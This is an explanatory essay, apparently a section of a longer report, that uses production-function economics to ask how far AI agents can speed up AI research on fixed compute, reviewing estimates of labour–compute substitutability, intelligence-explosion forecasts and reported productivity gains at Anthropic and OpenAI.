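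Checking open-ended research can cost more than producing it. Kirgis and colleagues say that a thorough review takes an expert days, which is why they studied only two papers. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, two eight-hour days of review would cost $2,400, about twice the cost of either Opus agent's model calls.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some alignment research is so hard to judge that both people and AI agents will miss systematic errors in it. Paying for more review may therefore not be enough to catch them, and a developer could cover all three costs and still wrongly conclude that a system is safe.

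## How much research can automation do on a fixed compute budget?

AI research agents run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments they design. If a laboratory has a fixed number of chips for research, each chip that runs an agent is unavailable for experiments. A method that improves agents by using more inference therefore leaves less compute for testing their ideas.

### Dividing the chips

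Let L be the amount of AI research labour, K the compute for experiments, and c the compute that one unit of labour takes. If the total research budget is C, then

cL + K = C.

Research output, Y, could be the number of useful results in a month. Economists often describe output from two inputs with a Cobb–Douglas formula, which with equal weights is

Y = √(L × K).

Doubling both inputs doubles output, while doubling only one raises it by 41%. The laboratory maximizes output by splitting its budget equally between the two, which yields C / (2√c). The formula leaves out human researchers, who take up no chips.

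Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 chips, and its output is the square root of the product of its agents' work and the number of chips it keeps for experiments. If each agent needs one chip, the laboratory can run 1,000 agents and keep 1,000 chips for experiments, which gives an output of 1,000. Now suppose it gives each agent ten times as much inference, which makes the agent three times as productive. The agents' 1,000 chips now support 100 agents, which do the work of 300. Output falls to √(300 × 1,000), or about 548, a loss of about 45%.

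In this model, extra inference is worthwhile only if it multiplies an agent's productivity by more than it multiplies the agent's compute. Most of the methods described earlier have diminishing returns, so beyond some point they no longer meet this condition.

The exception is a task that agents can't do at all at the lower setting. A hundred agents that sometimes find a proof are better than a thousand that never do, however much compute each of the hundred uses. A laboratory therefore does best to run agents at the lower setting wherever they work, and to keep long traces and large searches for the steps where those agents fail.

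### When experiments are the limit

In the Cobb–Douglas formula, labour can make up for scarce experiments without limit. With K fixed, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times the output. Real research may be less flexible, because some experiments have to be run however much labour is available.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this flexibility. When labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of labour to experiments by σ%. The Cobb–Douglas function has σ = 1. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can largely replace the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either caps output.

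With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the formula becomes

Y = 2LK / (L + K).

When L = K = 1, output is 1. Ten times the labour raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times raises it to 1.98. Unlimited free researchers could at most double the original output.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which companies of 100 people do the work of organisations of 100,000. If research labour grew by the same factor of a thousand while experiments stayed fixed, output would rise 32-fold under a Cobb–Douglas production function, but only twofold if the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments (σ) were 0.5.

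The ceiling also depends on the laboratory's initial ratio of experiment compute to labour, K/L, in the units of the formula. With σ = 0.5, adding labour can multiply output by at most 1 + K/L. Output could rise tenfold if the laboratory starts with nine times as much experiment compute as labour, but by only 11% if it starts with nine times as much labour as experiment compute.

Cheaper inference lowers c, so the same chips can run more agents. It does not by itself lower the compute that an experiment needs. This table shows how output changes if the laboratory redivides its budget each time c falls:

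| Compute per unit of labour (c) | Output, Cobb–Douglas | Output, σ = 0.5 | Share of chips for experiments, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 76% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 3.3 | 91% |
| close to 0 | no limit | 4 | nearly 100% |

The last column shows why the ceiling is now 4 instead of 2. As agents need less compute, the laboratory can move their half of the chips to experiments, which doubles K. After that, making agents more efficient hardly helps. Adding chips still helps, because doubling C doubles output in every row. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In this example, a 17-fold increase in research compute would raise output far more than agents that needed no compute at all.

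### Opposite answers from the same data

Nobody has measured σ for AI research directly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer it from how four developers had divided their spending. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted

ln(research compute / employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute).

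Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. The more developers increased their compute per employee in response, the higher the estimate of σ.

The fit gave σ = 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. But if useful experiments have to be close in size to the latest model, a fixed amount of compute allows fewer of them as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. This gave σ = −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

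The answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same years, spending on compute grew relative to spending on wages. Spending more on compute as it gets cheaper suggests that it is replacing labor, whereas spending more on it as experiments get more expensive suggests that labor cannot replace it.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both fits in several ways:

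| Data or method | σ, total compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences on pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They call the results qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, in the range for complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.67, so it doesn't rule out complements either.

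The data on research compute are especially weak. One press report put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every developer in every year. Using a fixed ratio assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the estimate depends only on how the number of employees changed. If the first version were right, adding training compute to the equation should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero.

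### What σ decides

The value of σ matters because better algorithms can increase the supply of AI labour on a fixed number of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

F is the research effort from experiments and labour together, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1, to account for duplicated work when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI can replace human researchers, L grows in step with A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of the AI.

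Whether this feedback leads to explosive growth, with no extra hardware, depends on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (labour's weight) × λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

If φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, the sum is 1.2 with substitutes, and growth explodes. Under Cobb–Douglas with equal weights, the sum is 0.8 and growth slows down. With complements, the condition fails because compute caps effort. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

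### Why compute may matter less

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that limited research compute will probably not stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages. It responds to researchers at Epoch AI, who had cited an estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Davidson calculates that if AI research were similar, unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress only about sixfold.

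His figures assume equal weights and equal starting amounts of labour and compute. The ceiling is lower if compute already accounts for most research spending. For a laboratory that minimises its costs, it is (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is compute's share of that spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the other two-thirds, the ceilings would be:

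| σ | Maximum speed-up, compute half of spending | Maximum speed-up, compute two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

When σ is close to 1, small differences in its value greatly change how much research automation can do. Estimates from other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher value in AI research.

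With abundant labour, a laboratory could use its compute more carefully by choosing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, testing ideas on smaller models and optimising every part of its software. A washing-machine factory with more workers has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Davidson therefore thinks a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible, although this is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement.

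Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that ability with the same K, measured in chips. This is the most direct challenge to the simple model above, which treats the number of experiments as fixed.

The economic estimates themselves usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but automation could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. They are also based on the number of workers and don't account for workers being smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best. Longer-run estimates also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies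 eventually reorganise their work around the cheaper input, which AI agents might do in weeks.

A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because any efficiency gain also applies to the frontier model. Forethought replies that for ten years training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a strong argument against a σ close to zero, but a weaker one against values such as 0.7, because growing numbers of researchers could have made up for part of the shortage.

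Small experiments may also miss the improvements that matter most. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They consider an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. Better algorithms then raise capability only until A reaches T, after which progress stops until the developer has more compute. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods for large models because large models were what they were building. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work on small ones.

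Davidson's best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks, where an explosion means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use a milder standard. They give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. These odds assume that AI has already taken over all AI research.

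### Better-trained agents instead of more inference

A laboratory can also lower c by training its agents better. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, includes this choice for the whole economy. The share of work tasks that AI can automate depends on the scale of both training and inference compute, as does the amount of AI labour available for each automated task, so more inference can make up for less training. The model then determines how much to invest in chips and research, and how to divide compute between training and inference.

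Inference compute can widen the range of tasks that agents can do, or it can provide more labour on tasks they can already do. In the 45% example, these two uses compete for the same budget. Spending ten times as much on each agent makes sense for the first use but often not for the second.

Epoch AI has a simpler formula for the trade between training and inference:

output = I × T^a,

where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and a is the exchange rate between them in orders of magnitude, which Epoch takes to be around 1. Doubling both kinds of compute then gives four times the output, because the developer has twice as many copies and each is twice as efficient. On a fixed budget there is no such gain, and moving from an even split, the best choice at this exchange rate, to 90% inference would cut output by 64%.

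The formula assumes that twice as many copies always produce twice as much. That may be right for answering customers' questions, but copies doing research also need to run experiments. In the labour-and-experiments model, better training raises the labour each chip provides, but the ceiling from K remains. Training must also use the same stock of chips.

### Does AI research speed itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI capabilities could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires

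(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The return to research is estimated by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, which gives 1. The response of capability to algorithms is set at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. For the product of all three factors to exceed 1, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

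The current figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and get about 9% per point. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only labour, so total research effort, which includes experiments, rose by less.

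Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that the real gain was equivalent to staff working about 1.55 times as fast. Over the same 16 points, that is a gain of less than 3% per point.

Some other assumptions would reverse the result. If most of the gain is recent, the current rate is higher than the average. A fourfold gain over the last 8 points, for example, would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year for pre-training, but they also list a tenfold estimate for the whole process of building a model. With that figure and no other change, the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9%. It would rise again if research effort grew faster than they assume. Their conclusion that the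 feedback is not yet self-sustaining is therefore tentative, as they acknowledge.

Their model also implies that if a laboratory minimises its costs, the response of research effort to capability equals γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes on inference for AI researchers. The exponent γ converts a gain in agents' capability into an equivalent increase in their number. They estimate it at 0.15 to 0.3 from Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rates, so a model one ECI point higher does as much work as 16–35% more copies of the old one. For the response to reach 0.15, inference would have to take about half of all research spending if γ is 0.3, and practically all of it if γ is 0.15. No laboratory has published this share, and the estimate of γ comes from studies of much older models.

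Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose training has two necessary stages that take equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that stage's compute to zero, training still takes half as much compute as before. Progress would speed up rapidly while AI improved the first stage, then slow down until AI could improve the other stage too.

### What cheaper inference adds to the feedback

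Cunningham and colleagues also treat inference efficiency as a separate line of research. AI researchers can improve the software they run on, so that the same chips provide more labour, and the extra labour can work on training methods. This second loop could produce an acceleration even if the main loop were slightly too weak to do so alone.

Lowering the inference cost of automated research helps only if the extra labour finds more improvements. METR tested this with a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Contributors' accounts suggest that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. An agent found its first improvements for less, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of inference and experiments. This result comes from a single run, and a better agent might level off later. For this agent, though, cheaper inference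 would have funded more search when search was no longer finding much.

The same limit could appear even with unlimited chips for experiments, because the agent can run out of ideas it is able to find. This is a third constraint, alongside L and K.

### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automated research inside a company. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal research and engineering platform in August 2026. Anthropic rates its work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task while a person supervises. That share was less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

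A rough calculation suggests that these agents use only a small part of Anthropic's compute. Suppose each agent writes 50 tokens a second continuously, using a model with 100 billion active parameters. By the 2N rule, 30,000 agents then need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak, so at 14% of that speed the work takes about 2,100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the agents would use about 0.2% of that capacity. Long contexts and larger models could multiply this many times, but even a fiftyfold increase would bring the share to only about 9%.

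With equal weights and σ = 1, agents should get half of the research chips. If they get much less, there are several possible explanations. Labour may have a smaller weight than experiments, or σ may be below 1 and agents may already need little compute. People still do part of the work without using chips. Extra agents may also find too little to justify the compute they use, as in the NanoGPT contest. If either of the first two explanations is right, more efficient inference can't speed up research much.

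Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress. Redwood Research quotes the company as estimating that this would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, and replies that staff working five times as fast would probably be enough. The two formulas give these results, starting from L = K and with experiments held fixed:

| Increase in research labour | Output, Cobb–Douglas | Output, σ = 0.5 |
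|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood's estimate for Mythos Preview) | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times (reported by Anthropic's staff) | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 5 times (Redwood's threshold) | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 40 times (ten times the reported gain) | 6.3 times | 1.95 times |

Redwood's threshold fits Cobb–Douglas with equal weights fairly well, while Anthropic's is closer to the complements case. If staff really were four times as productive, Cobb–Douglas would predict a doubling. Anthropic didn't see one, so either the gain was smaller than reported or experiments and other bottlenecks limited its effect. At 1.55 times, the two formulas can't be distinguished.

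*Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about Mythos Preview's capability scores, argues that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and asks whether this could be the start of a faster trend. A single release can't show that, and the jump could also be explained by a larger model, which would mean it came from more training compute rather than faster research.

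People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates the most that research capacity could grow if compute were unlimited but AI could do only a share α of the tasks. If people move to the remaining tasks, capacity can rise by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. With σ = 0.5, automating half of the tasks allows at most a fourfold increase, and automating 90% allows a hundredfold one. If Claude fully automated the 26% of work that it now leads, and did nothing else, the limit would be 1.8. The real limit is less strict, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, but people still supervise the 26%.

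### Which records would help

Outsiders can't yet tell which of these limits matters most. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast the course of automated AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track measures including capital's share of research spending.

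Records that also separated the compute used by agents from the compute used for experiments could help test σ. As c falls and agents need less compute for the same work, their share of research compute should rise if they can replace experiments (σ > 1), stay the same if σ = 1, and fall if the two are complements (σ < 1). With σ = 0.5, a tenfold fall in c reduces the agents' share from 50% to 24%.

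Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The rise could reflect agents replacing experiments, but it would also occur if agents had just become able to do work that was beyond them before. In that case, the share could keep rising until agents had taken over the tasks they can do, and only after that could we judge from its path how far they can replace experiments.
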